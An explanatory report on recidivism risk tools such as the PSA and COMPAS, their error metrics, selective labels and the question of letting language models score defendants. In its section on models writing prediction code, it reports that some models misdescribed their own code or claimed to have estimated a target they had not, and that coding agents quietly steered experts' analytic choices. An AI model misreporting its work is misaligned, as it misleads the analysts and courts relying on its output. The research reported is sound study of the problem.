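# What recidivism prediction tools teach about AI models in justice systems

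## What risk tools are and where language models come in

Recidivism means a return to offending. Agencies nearly always measure it by new arrests, convictions or returns to prison, because those are the events they record. Courts, prisons, probation services and police have used statistical scores for decades to estimate who will reoffend, who will miss a court date and where crime will occur. A risk tool is a fixed scoring method, usually a points table or a regression, that uses a few recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely some future event is. A language model is a general-purpose AI system that reads and writes text, and its makers did not build it to predict crime. Justice agencies now use language models for a good deal of their paperwork, which raises the question of whether a model that can read a whole case file should also estimate risk.

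In a hypothetical US county, judges decide every morning which newly arrested people go home until trial and which stay in jail. Going home, called pretrial release, may come with bail or other conditions. The judges already see scores from a free, published risk tool. A supplier now offers a language model that would read the police report, criminal record and pretrial interview notes, then return a probability of rearrest and a paragraph of reasons. The county has to decide whether to let judges see the model's output.

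### Where predictions enter a criminal case

Justice systems use prediction tools at many stages, and the first can come before there is a defendant. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a RAND study for the Council on Criminal Justice, describes forecasting products such as PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, that estimate where and when crime is likely so that police can direct patrols. After an arrest, pretrial tools estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new offence. At sentencing, judges may see an estimate of the defendant's risk of recidivism. Prisons use scores to choose a security level or predict violence in custody, and the federal prison system assesses every inmate with a tool called PATTERN, whose result affects eligibility for a shorter sentence. Parole boards use scores when considering release, and probation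 services use them to decide whom to supervise closely.

In England and Wales, a single assessment can inform several of these decisions about the same person. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) explains that the risk assessment a probation officer prepares for the sentencing court may later help determine the prisoner's security category. A mistake in that assessment can therefore affect decisions made after sentencing.

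Agencies almost always describe these scores as advice to a human who makes the decision. Warren and colleagues still classify a tool as high risk if it scores individuals, because advisory scores often affect what happens to people.

### One defendant on a points table

The imagined county now uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which predicts three outcomes before trial: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which now supports the courts that use the tool. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide.

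The invented defendant is 22, and police have arrested him for stealing a car. He was on release in an open shoplifting case. He has one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour that could have led to jail, but he was only fined. Eight months ago he missed a hearing and the court issued a warrant. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each fact. A dash below means that a factor is not used in that score.

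| Factor | This defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Violent charge and aged 20 or under | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Any prior conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
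| Prior violent convictions | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearings, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearings, older | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Reported result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in the definitions. Suppose he had never heard of the open shoplifting case and nobody had served him with the warrant before this arrest. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), the case would not count as a pending charge, so his new-arrest total would drop from 7 to 4 and his score from 5 to 3. If instead he had turned 23 before the arrest, his total would drop by two points and his score would be 4. If instead officers had booked him for assault rather than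 theft, his violence total would rise from 2 to 4, the threshold for the violence flag, and the flag would remain unless the charge later changed.

The manual restricts staff to administrative records of the person's adult history. They may not count anything he tells an interviewer, and they should not complete the assessment if the state or national criminal history database is down. The organisation's *PSA Requirements* (2022) also prohibit scoring by hand, to avoid human error. They require the county to print the answers to all nine factors on each report next to the three separate scores, so anyone in the courtroom who doubts the 5 can see which answers produced it.

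A score of 5 is a point on a scale, not a probability or a recommendation. Fresno County, California, publishes a leaflet by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, *Public Safety Assessment*, that pairs a new-arrest score of 2 with a success rate of 85%, meaning that about 15 in 100 people with that score are arrested again. How a court responds to a score depends on a local policy, the release conditions matrix, which matches scores to levels of supervision. Detention depends on state law, and the judge makes the decision.

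### COMPAS, the Level of Service tools and the statistics behind them

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from the company Equivant, formerly Northpointe. Agencies have used it for sentencing, prison placement and supervision, and it is best known for a dispute over whether its errors are fair to Black defendants. Equivant publishes little about how it calculates the scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that researchers who tried to reconstruct the method found something close to a linear model, in which each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

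The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) dates from the 1990s and is one of the world's most widely used risk tools for sentencing and probation. It developed from clinical psychology and criminology as a structured alternative to a clinician's impression. Agencies typically use it to guide treatment.

Most of these tools use old-fashioned statistics, though press coverage tends to call them all AI. The PSA's weights, for instance, appear to come from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi looked for tools in use that rely on machine learning, meaning methods that search through many possible formulas for the one that predicts best. They could identify only one, a parole tool in Pennsylvania that combines many decision trees. They suggest that one reason more advanced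 methods have not clearly done better is that machine learning gains most when the data are rich, as with audio, video or text, and a risk tool typically uses only age, criminal history and a few other facts.

Warren and colleagues count statistical risk tools as AI. But *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the inspectorate that oversees probation in England and Wales, classifies the probation service's long-standing assessment system, OASys, as actuarial and not AI. A county rule that applies to "AI" could therefore cover the PSA or miss it, depending on which definition the drafters use.

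### Reading the errors from one table

Suppose the county looks back at 1,000 defendants its judges released. Police rearrested 300 of them before trial. The tool had flagged 300 of the 1,000 as high risk, and police rearrested 180 of those.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 580 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

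The base rate is the share of the whole group with the predicted outcome, here 30%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flagged, 180 of 300, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged, 120 of 700, or 17%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who went on to have the outcome, 180 of 300, also 60%. It equals the sensitivity here only because the tool flagged as many people as police rearrested.

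A judge assessing a flagged defendant needs the positive predictive value, which here means that six in ten flagged people were later arrested and four in ten were not. A defendant who would not go on to be arrested has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is his chance of being flagged anyway.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a tool predicts reoffending. The tool got 760 of the 1,000 right, or 76%, but a tool that never flagged anyone would have scored 70%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a more extreme example, in which fewer than 5% of people reoffend and a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

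These figures also depend on where the county sets the threshold for "high risk". If a lower threshold led the tool to flag 500 people, including 240 of the 300 who were later arrested, sensitivity would rise to 80%. The false positive rate would more than double, to 37%, and the positive predictive value would fall to 48%. The better threshold depends on how many needless flags the county will accept for each arrest it anticipates, and statistics can't determine that number.

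Two further measures do not depend on the threshold. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the county's tool produced only the flag, its AUC would be 0.71, counting ties as half. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes, so about 30% of people scored at 30% should have the outcome. A tool that gave flagged people a 60% chance of rearrest and everyone else 17% would be well calibrated on this table, since police rearrested 120 of the 700 unflagged people. That 17% matches the false positive rate by coincidence. A tool that gave the same two groups 80% and 40% would have the same AUC, but judges who relied on it would greatly overestimate the risk of rearrest.

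All of this covers only released people. Nobody knows what the defendants who stayed in jail would have done, a problem researchers call selective labels.

### What changes when a language model does the job

The most obvious change is in the input. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three kinds of information: recorded facts, such as age and charges; meaningful details that no database holds, such as an expression of remorse; and noise, such as demeanour, that sways people without predicting much. A points table uses only the recorded facts. A language model that reads the file also gets whatever an officer or interviewer wrote down about the other two. It might pick up that the defendant missed his hearing because he was in hospital, which the PSA does not take into account, but it would also pick up that he was surly with the arresting officer. Machine learning does best on rich data such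 as text, so the supplier can reasonably argue that the model could predict better than nine factors. The county would need to test that claim empirically, because reading a few impressive summaries cannot settle it.

With a language model, the source of the number also changes. Each PSA weight is based on hundreds of thousands of past cases with known outcomes. Calder and colleagues expect most policing tools to run on commercial, general-purpose models that users steer with written instructions, and they describe further training on police data as rare. Such a model has learned from a vast body of text, so when it returns "35%", that figure may not correspond to any group of past defendants of whom 35% were rearrested. The model also lacks the county's base rate unless someone supplies it. The county could train the model on its own past cases, but it would then need good outcome data,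 as it would for a new points table.

The PSA's explanation for a score is the arithmetic that produced it, while a language model writes a justification in fluent prose. A busy judge may find that prose far more persuasive than a column of points. But the model generates it the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that it names the facts that affected the score. The justification can also include things that are not in the file. Calder and colleagues note that connecting a model to a fixed store of documents reduces such inventions but does not eliminate them.

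Finally, a tool built on a language model may not give consistent answers about the same defendant. The PSA table from 2020 will give the car-theft defendant the same scores whenever someone applies it. But a supplier can replace the model behind a product, or reword its standing instructions, without changing the product's name, and even one version may answer differently when a clerk submits the same file twice. Fixed tools have a milder form of this problem because the conditions around them change. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite official studies from 2024 that found the English prediction tools needed revalidating as patterns of offending changed.

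### What language models do in justice agencies now

The largest documented use is note-taking. Justice Transcribe, a Ministry of Justice tool in England and Wales, transcribes and summarises meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise. By mid-September 2026, it had summarised more than 1.5 million meetings and more than 12,000 officers had access, according to the ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. The ministry is also piloting a tool that turns recorded interviews into draft notes for pre-sentence reports, which an officer then reviews. Immigration judges have their own transcription tool. Probation staff can search case notes by meaning, which finds relevant entries even when the wording differs or words are misspelt. The UK government's *Prisons and probation* describes another system that extracts key details from emailed court warrants so that they reach the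 right prison promptly.

The ministry reports that Justice Transcribe halves the time officers spend on notes. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues are more cautious about such savings, because staff have to check what the tools produce and the work can shift to other people. When Hertfordshire police tried a language model that wrote witness statements, officers saved time, but disclosure staff and prosecutors then had to deal with every version of each statement.

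In the United States, the best evidence on judges comes from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), which surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in late 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review at 15.5%. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports figures of 7.3% each for summarising and for drafting documents that never enter the case file. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that fewer than 5% used AI to inform or make decisions. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely to reply, and the survey did not cover the state and county judges who handle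 most bail hearings. Some judges have gone further than the averages suggest. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes a magistrate judge in Florida who used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

Language models that estimate a person's chance of reoffending exist mostly in research. The English prison service predicts behaviour with a much simpler tool, which uses age and past conduct in custody to estimate how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the next year. The ministry classes it as "non-generative AI". McClory-Tiarks and colleagues found that AI in probation was used only for administrative tasks, and that its use in risk assessment was still a proposal. The risk tools that Warren and colleagues catalogue for American agencies rely mainly on structured records.

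An agency can easily cross this boundary by accident, though. Calder and colleagues list 15 policing tasks for language models, one of which is answering the questions on a risk-assessment form from the transcript of a witness interview. The form and any scoring rule stay the same, but the model now supplies the answers. In the imagined county, a clerk might ask a language model to read a messy out-of-state record and report whether a charge is still pending. The model's answer would then determine three points on the new-arrest scale, even though no one had approved a new risk tool. The summaries and transcripts that agencies file today will also become data for later predictions.

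### The county's checks, in order

The county should start by defining what the score is supposed to predict. Rearrest is a recorded proxy for crime that nobody observed directly, and a precise forecast of the wrong outcome is of no use to a judge. The county can then test whether the model ranks people correctly by risk, and only after that whether its percentages match what happened, because a tool that cannot rank people has little to offer even if its averages are accurate. Next, it compares errors between groups, which requires choosing among definitions of fairness that cannot all hold at once. A model that reads free text also needs a test that a points table does not, for bias introduced by names, dialect and how an officer describes events.

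The county has to confirm that it is using the version that was tested, because passing those tests means little if it installs a different one. It then has to study how people use the tool. Judges will sometimes depart from the tool's recommendation, which is called an override, and the county needs to know when they do and whether release decisions get better or worse. It also has to look for feedback loops, in which a prediction changes the records used to make or evaluate later predictions. Defendants, who may spend weeks in jail because of a paragraph, need a way to see what the model read and to contest it.

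## Deciding what the score should predict

Every later check compares the score with a recorded outcome, so a score that predicts a poorly chosen outcome can pass them all. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) recounts an example from American health care. A widely used algorithm predicted patients' medical costs as a proxy for how much care they needed. Its cost predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients, so comparing them with actual costs would not have revealed the problem. Spending reflected need differently in the two groups, and at the same score Black patients were considerably sicker.

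The imagined county's courts and police already record missed hearings, new arrests of any kind, and new arrests for violence. The county has to choose which of these the score should predict, although none is exactly what a judge wants to know.

### What missed hearings and arrests measure

A court records a failure to appear the same way whether the defendant left the state or his bus was late. A text reminder or bus fare might bring the late man to court, but neither would bring back the one who fled. A judge who sees a high score for failure to appear cannot tell which problem to expect.

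"Any rearrest" is an even broader category. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Of those whom judges released before trial, 15.2% missed a court date. Police rearrested 25.8% before the case ended, but only 3.7% for a violent crime and 1.9% for murder, rape or robbery. About six in seven of the people rearrested had no new arrest for violence. A judge who reads "high risk of rearrest" may picture an assault, though a new arrest would most likely be for something much less serious.

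An arrest also depends on where the police are. Suppose 20 of every 100 released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence before trial. Officers patrol one neighbourhood heavily and catch half of the offenders there, but catch only a quarter in the other. The recorded rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A tool fitted to those records will rate people from the heavily patrolled neighbourhood as twice as risky, and the rating will appear accurate when checked against the same records. The distortion can grow if police chose where to patrol based on earlier predictions.

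How much this affects comparisons between racial groups seems to depend on the offence. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) cite research documenting unequal policing of offences that leave officers a lot of discretion, particularly drug possession. For violent crime, they cite studies comparing arrests with victimisation surveys, which ask people about crimes they have suffered, including those the police never heard about. These comparisons suggest that the racial gap in violent arrests comes from differences in involvement in violent crime rather than in detection. Laqueur and Copus therefore predicted violent felony arrests as well as arrests of any kind.

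That is a reasonable argument for preferring violent arrests, but it does not rule out bias in any particular police department. Victims can describe only offenders they saw, and a general pattern may not hold in one county. Officers also choose the charge at booking, so whether an arrest counts as violent depends partly on how police label a scuffle. Violent arrests are also rare. At New York's rate, 600 released defendants would produce about 22, which is very few for building or testing a tool.

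Unequal policing can affect a tool's inputs as well as the outcome it predicts. If police have arrested Black residents more readily for the same conduct, a long arrest record predicts less about a Black defendant's future than about a white defendant's. Laqueur and Copus point out that a model that doesn't use race will then tend to overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

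### The defendants whose outcome nobody sees

Even a well-chosen outcome is missing from the data for many of the people the county cares about. Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 newly arrested defendants, and police rearrest 120 of those 600 before trial, a rate of 20%. The other 400 wait in jail, so they can't be rearrested in the community.

If judges had released all 1,000 people, the rearrest rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 52%. It would have been 12% if police had rearrested none of the 400 people in jail, leaving the total at 120, and 52% if they had rearrested all of them, raising the total to 520. Any figure in between requires an assumption about the people in jail. If they were as likely to be rearrested as the released group, they would add 80 arrests and the rate would be 20%, while if they were twice as likely, they would add 160 and the rate would be 28%.

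This is the selective labels problem, and it gets worse when judges act on information that isn't in the records. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of gang tattoos. Suppose judges jail every young defendant who has one, and the records don't mention tattoos. Only young people without tattoos are released, so a tool that learned from them would underestimate the risk of releasing those who were jailed. The tool can also overestimate risk, if judges jail people for reasons that happen to go with lower risk.

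Laqueur and Copus had an unusual chance to measure the problem because New York prisoners who are refused parole are eventually released. They fitted a model to 4,168 men whom the state parole board released between 2012 and 2015, then applied it to 6,784 men whom the board had refused and who left prison when their sentences expired. The model's predictions for any arrest within three years were about right. For violent felony arrests, it predicted a rate of 9%, but the actual rate was 11.7%, or 30% higher.

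The model could be tested again in 2017, when the board released 31% of applicants, up from an average of 20%, after bad press and some new appointments. The model predicted that 15% of those released that year would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the whole gap came from the extra people the earlier board would have refused, their risk was about 50% higher than predicted. The model correctly predicted that 3% would be arrested for a violent offence.

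These errors are small compared with the range from 12% to 52%. If the county's 400 jailed defendants were 30% riskier than its released ones, the overall rate would be 22.4%, and if they were 50% riskier, it would be 24%. But the New York board may be a favourable case. Laqueur and Copus found only a weak relationship between its decisions and predicted risk, and suspect that it was responding to the seriousness of the original crime or to fear of a political backlash. When decisions have little to do with risk, the people refused tend to be about as risky as the people released. A county whose judges are good at identifying risky defendants would have a bigger gap in risk between the two groups. It also can't run the same test, because most of its jailed defendants never get a comparable period of pretrial freedom.

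Researchers are still working on this problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses new statistical methods from Ben-Michael and co-authors for judging a proposed system on data that the existing decision-makers generated. Ben-Michael and co-authors demonstrated the methods in a criminal justice setting.

### Risk under past decisions and risk under a given decision

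Past decisions also affect the outcomes that the county does record. Statisticians write X for the known facts about a person, Y for the recorded outcome, and E[Y | X] for the average outcome among people with those facts, which is a probability when the outcome is yes or no. A model fitted to old case files in the ordinary way estimates E[Y | X], so it predicts the risk under whatever mix of decisions past judges made.

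A judge needs the risk under one particular decision, such as release without conditions. If Y(0) is what would happen to the person under that decision, the score should estimate E[Y(0) | X], where X is the information the tool uses about the person.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Judges release 50 without conditions, and police rearrest 20 of them. Judges put the other 50 under close supervision, and police rearrest 10. The overall rearrest rate for defendants with this record, E[Y | X], is 30%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the risk without conditions is 40%. If the county then decided to release everyone below 35% without supervision, these defendants would qualify because supervision had reduced rearrests in half the group, and the new rule would remove that supervision.

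The gap also appears in real data. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, choose to investigate about half of hotline reports. Zhang and Coston cite estimates that 25% of the children had a further report, but that 30% would have had one if staff had investigated nobody, and 20% if they had investigated everyone.

One way to estimate E[Y(0) | X] is to fit the model only to people who received the decision in question. This uses the formula E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0], where T = 0 means the defendant was released without conditions. Another is to weight each of those defendants by the inverse of the chance that someone with the same record would be released without conditions. If judges release one in four such people unconditionally, each person released this way counts four times.

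Both methods need the same assumptions:

- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision on file. This fails if some people "without conditions" in fact had to check in with an officer every week.
- **No interference.** One defendant's outcome does not depend on the decision about another. This could fail for two men who steal cars together if a judge jails one of them.
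- **Conditional ignorability.** Among people with the same recorded facts, the judge's decision is unrelated to how they would behave if released. The unrecorded tattoo breaks this assumption.
- **Overlap.** Judges sometimes made the decision in question for every kind of person the county wants to score. If they never release anyone charged with murder, the records contain no basis for a prediction about such defendants.

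Ignorability is the hardest to defend in a bail court, because the judge sees things about the defendant that the database doesn't record. A simpler mistake is to code jailed defendants as "not rearrested". That would give the 1,000 defendants above a rearrest rate of 12%, the bottom of the possible range, and make the people whom judges always jail look the safest.

### How researchers handled the problem with New York bail data

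Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could choose whom to jail before trial better than New York's judges did. Their data covered 758,027 defendants with a bail decision, 73.6% of whom were released before trial. They trained a machine-learning model on part of the released group, using age, current charge and criminal history but not race, and tested it on cases they had held back. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so the main outcome was failure to appear. They call this outcome "crime" for convenience, which readers who know only the headline results can easily miss.

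The judges' decisions often conflicted with the model's predictions. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court.

To find out whether the model's choices would have been better, the researchers used the fact that the outcome is unknown only when the model would release someone whom a judge jailed. When it would jail someone whom a judge released, the records show what that person did. The researchers also had a natural experiment, because cases within a given courthouse and period are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

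The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. The researchers could match that reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more if they started with the defendants the lenient judges released and jailed those with the highest predicted risk first. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, but it assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at noticing hidden risk. To test that assumption, the researchers fitted a model to the defendants the lenient judges released and used it to predict outcomes for those the stricter judges released. The predictions were close to the actual outcomes, which they would not have been if the lenient judges were better at noticing hidden risk.

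A more ambitious simulation, which produced the better-known results, re-ranked all defendants, so the model released some whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. At the judges' release rate, failures to appear fell by 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

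Those figures assume ignorability, so the researchers also tried an extreme alternative in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. The reduction in missed hearings shrank to 58.3% of the original estimate, or about 14%, and the reduction in jailing shrank to 44.2%, or just under 19%. It is impressive that both reductions remain under that assumption. But the 42% estimate depends most heavily on guesses about people nobody released, which matters to a county that hopes to use a tool to empty its jail. Both figures also assume that judges would follow the model every time.

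The same simulation shows how much the choice of outcome matters. A model trained to predict missed hearings would have reduced arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3% at the judges' release rate. A model trained on those arrests instead, with the same defendants and method, would have reduced them by 57.3% and still done better than the judges on missed hearings.

### When a language model writes the prediction code

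A county analyst building a risk tool in 2026 might well ask a language model to write the code. Unless the analyst specifies which outcome the tool should predict, the model's code will in effect determine it. Zhang and Coston tested whether language models detect that past decisions have affected the recorded outcomes.

The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each request described a dataset, listed its columns, showed ten sample rows and asked for Python code to build a predictive model. The settings were child welfare, health care and employment, and none involved courts or policing. In each setting, the right target was the outcome without intervention, such as the risk that a family would be reported again if staff did not investigate.

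The researchers wrote seven versions of each request. The first gave only the basic task. The next three added a plain-language account of how the decision might affect outcomes, with increasing detail about the target. The fifth gave the target in mathematical notation along with the ignorability assumption, the sixth told the model to train only on people who had received no intervention, and the seventh combined the fifth and sixth. Child welfare had two datasets and the other settings had one each. The researchers ran every combination of model, dataset and version 30 times, which produced 9,240 responses. A language model graded the responses without running the code, and one of the researchers checked samples by hand. For the newer models, the grader and the researcher agreed about the code in 104 of 105 cases.

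The table gives the share of responses whose code used an acceptable method for estimating the outcome without intervention.

| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Least detailed plain-language account | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Least detailed plain-language account | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
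| Target, assumption and method | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Newer models do better, but their performance without guidance varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in 24 of 30 child-welfare responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, though both did so in all 30 employment responses. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment data helped because it is well known in the research on this problem. If so, the 78% is weak evidence of how models would perform on a county's own bail records.

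The near-perfect results with a plain-language account should also be interpreted with care. In the child-welfare version, the account included the remark that outcomes might differ because investigation "may have protective effects", and an analyst who writes that has already spotted the problem. The request without guidance contained the relevant facts, since its list of columns explained that investigated families were referred for counselling and home visits, but most responses did not use them in the code.

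When the newer models had no guidance, they often described the problem in prose but wrote code that did nothing about it. This happened in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of health care responses and 14% of employment responses. Of the 86 child-welfare responses with this mismatch, 63 included an explicit warning that the predictions were not estimates of risk without intervention. That warning helps an analyst who reads the explanation, but a judge who is shown the scores will not see it.

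With plain-language guidance, 8.1% of responses from some older models wrongly claimed to have estimated the intended target or misdescribed their own code, compared with 0.15% for the newer models. When the request specified which people to train on, only 21% of the newer models' responses with suitable code named any assumption that would make the method valid. The county would have to ask for those assumptions and then judge whether they hold in its courtrooms.

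### Who chooses the outcome when an agent helps

A county could reply that its analyst will make the important choices and leave only the programming to the AI. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes this as the usual assumption. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by the company's researchers Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a test of it in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with questions like those above. Each participant analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended a policy. At several points there were two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour, without the participants' knowledge.

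In a study described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), participants evaluated an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For the choice of outcome measure, the figure was 92%, according to Zhang and Coston. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they justified their choices.

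Following the agent was not a mistake in that experiment, because both options were reasonable. In bail, the options can be equally defensible and still send different people to jail. Whether to predict missed hearings or violence is a policy choice, and the county should make it in writing before an analyst uses a coding agent. Otherwise the model's default may determine what the score predicts, and the analyst may sincerely remember having made that choice.

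### What "will this person reoffend?" asks a language model to predict

The supplier's product would skip the coding, give a language model the case file and ask for a probability. Zhang and Coston did not test this approach. The question "Will this person reoffend?" doesn't specify which events count, over what period, or what decision the answer will inform. In the New York City data, an average released defendant's probability of reoffending is 25.8% if that means any rearrest before trial and 1.9% if it means rearrest for murder, rape or robbery. The period also matters. Among the New York parolees, 17.6% of the 2017 group had an arrest within one year, while about 31% of those released from 2012 to 2015 had one within three.

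A language model that hasn't been trained on case outcomes will still produce a risk score, but the score won't be based on how past cases turned out. Much of the text about reoffending in its training data is probably about convicted people leaving prison or cases violent enough to make the news. Neither is a good basis for predicting what a defendant awaiting trial for car theft will do.

The county can ask a better question, one whose answer it can check, such as "If the court releases this man today without conditions, will police arrest him for a violent felony before his case ends?" But precise wording helps less here than it did in Zhang and Coston's experiment, where it led to code that an analyst could fit to real outcomes. A model that answers directly has no such outcomes to fit, however clear the question is.

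The county could instead train the model on its own past cases. The model would predict whichever outcome the county had recorded, under the decisions its judges had made, so all the problems above would still apply. Giving the model the whole file might make ignorability easier to defend, because interview notes include some information that the judge had and a points table omits. But the more detail the model uses, the harder it becomes to find released defendants who resemble each jailed one, which weakens overlap. Zhang and Coston advise analysts to specify which predictors were available before the decision. For a case file, that means excluding everything written from the bail hearing onward, since a later note about a jail visit would reveal what the judge decided.

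## Testing whether the tool ranks people correctly

Once the county has chosen an outcome, it can check whether people with higher scores have that outcome more often. AUC measures this. An AUC of 0.70 means that about 70% of the time, a defendant who was rearrested has a higher score than one who wasn't. The check needs only scores and recorded outcomes, so researchers have often run it on older tools, and a few have now tried this or a similar check on language models.

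### How well risk tools separate people

*Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 systematic review of models for predicting recidivism, gives a mid-range AUC of 0.74. The review treats 0 as no predictive power, but guessing scores 0.5, so 0.74 is about halfway between guessing and a perfect ranking. A model with that score is useful to an agency sorting thousands of people, but it is less reassuring about any one defendant. If you pair each person who reoffends with each person who doesn't, the model ranks the wrong person as higher risk in about a quarter of the pairs.

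A tool can also do much better in one place than in another. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested the LSI-R on 1,954 people on probation in a southwestern US state and 311 people under supervision in a midwestern one. In the southwestern state, 74% of the people who reoffended were in the half of the group that the tool rated riskier, compared with 62% in the midwestern state. Random ranking would give about 50%. An AUC based only on which half each person was in would be about 0.63 for the southwestern group and 0.58 for the midwestern one, though the tool's full scale presumably does somewhat better. The southwestern records counted returns to custody and the midwestern ones counted arrests, which may explain some of the difference. Chance may also explain some of it, since only about 90 people in the midwestern group reoffended.

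A tool's AUC can be lower in a new place even if its scores predict rearrest just as well there. Suppose a tool scores people only by age, and police rearrest 40% of young defendants and 10% of older ones everywhere. In a county that releases 500 of each, the tool's AUC is 0.70. In a county that releases 100 young defendants and 900 older ones, it is 0.62, because most pairs of defendants have the same score and the tool can't rank one above the other. The AUC also falls when judges jail the people who look riskiest, because the people they release are then more alike.

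Other drops in AUC occur because the tool ranks people less accurately in the new place. A formula can pick up chance patterns in its developers' data that don't hold elsewhere, and local clerks may record prior convictions or missed hearings differently. Either way, a high AUC from another state is weak evidence of how well the tool will work in the county's own courts.

Who did the testing also matters, because a developer can choose a sample, follow-up period and outcome that favor the tool without falsifying anything. The records behind the two LSI-R results came from researchers who had not developed the tool, so those modest figures are easier to believe.

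### Laypeople against COMPAS

By 2018 agencies had used COMPAS to assess more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether it predicted reoffending more accurately than members of the public. They used records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose COMPAS scores and later arrests the news organisation ProPublica had published. Each of 400 people recruited online read 50 short descriptions of a defendant's age, sex, current charge and previous offences, and predicted, yes or no, whether the person would commit another crime within two years.

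The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right 67% of the time, as Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports.

In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues raised the testable objection that the experiment had made the task too easy for people. The descriptions contained only facts that help to predict rearrest, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. A judge gets a thick file, much of it irrelevant, and seldom learns whether the person was rearrested. The critics also pointed out that COMPAS's small lead over individual participants was statistically significant. COMPAS only tied with the pooled answers of 20 people, and a bail hearing normally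 has one judge. Several of these critics had spent their careers developing and studying risk tools, so they were hardly neutral, although none had ties to COMPAS or its maker.

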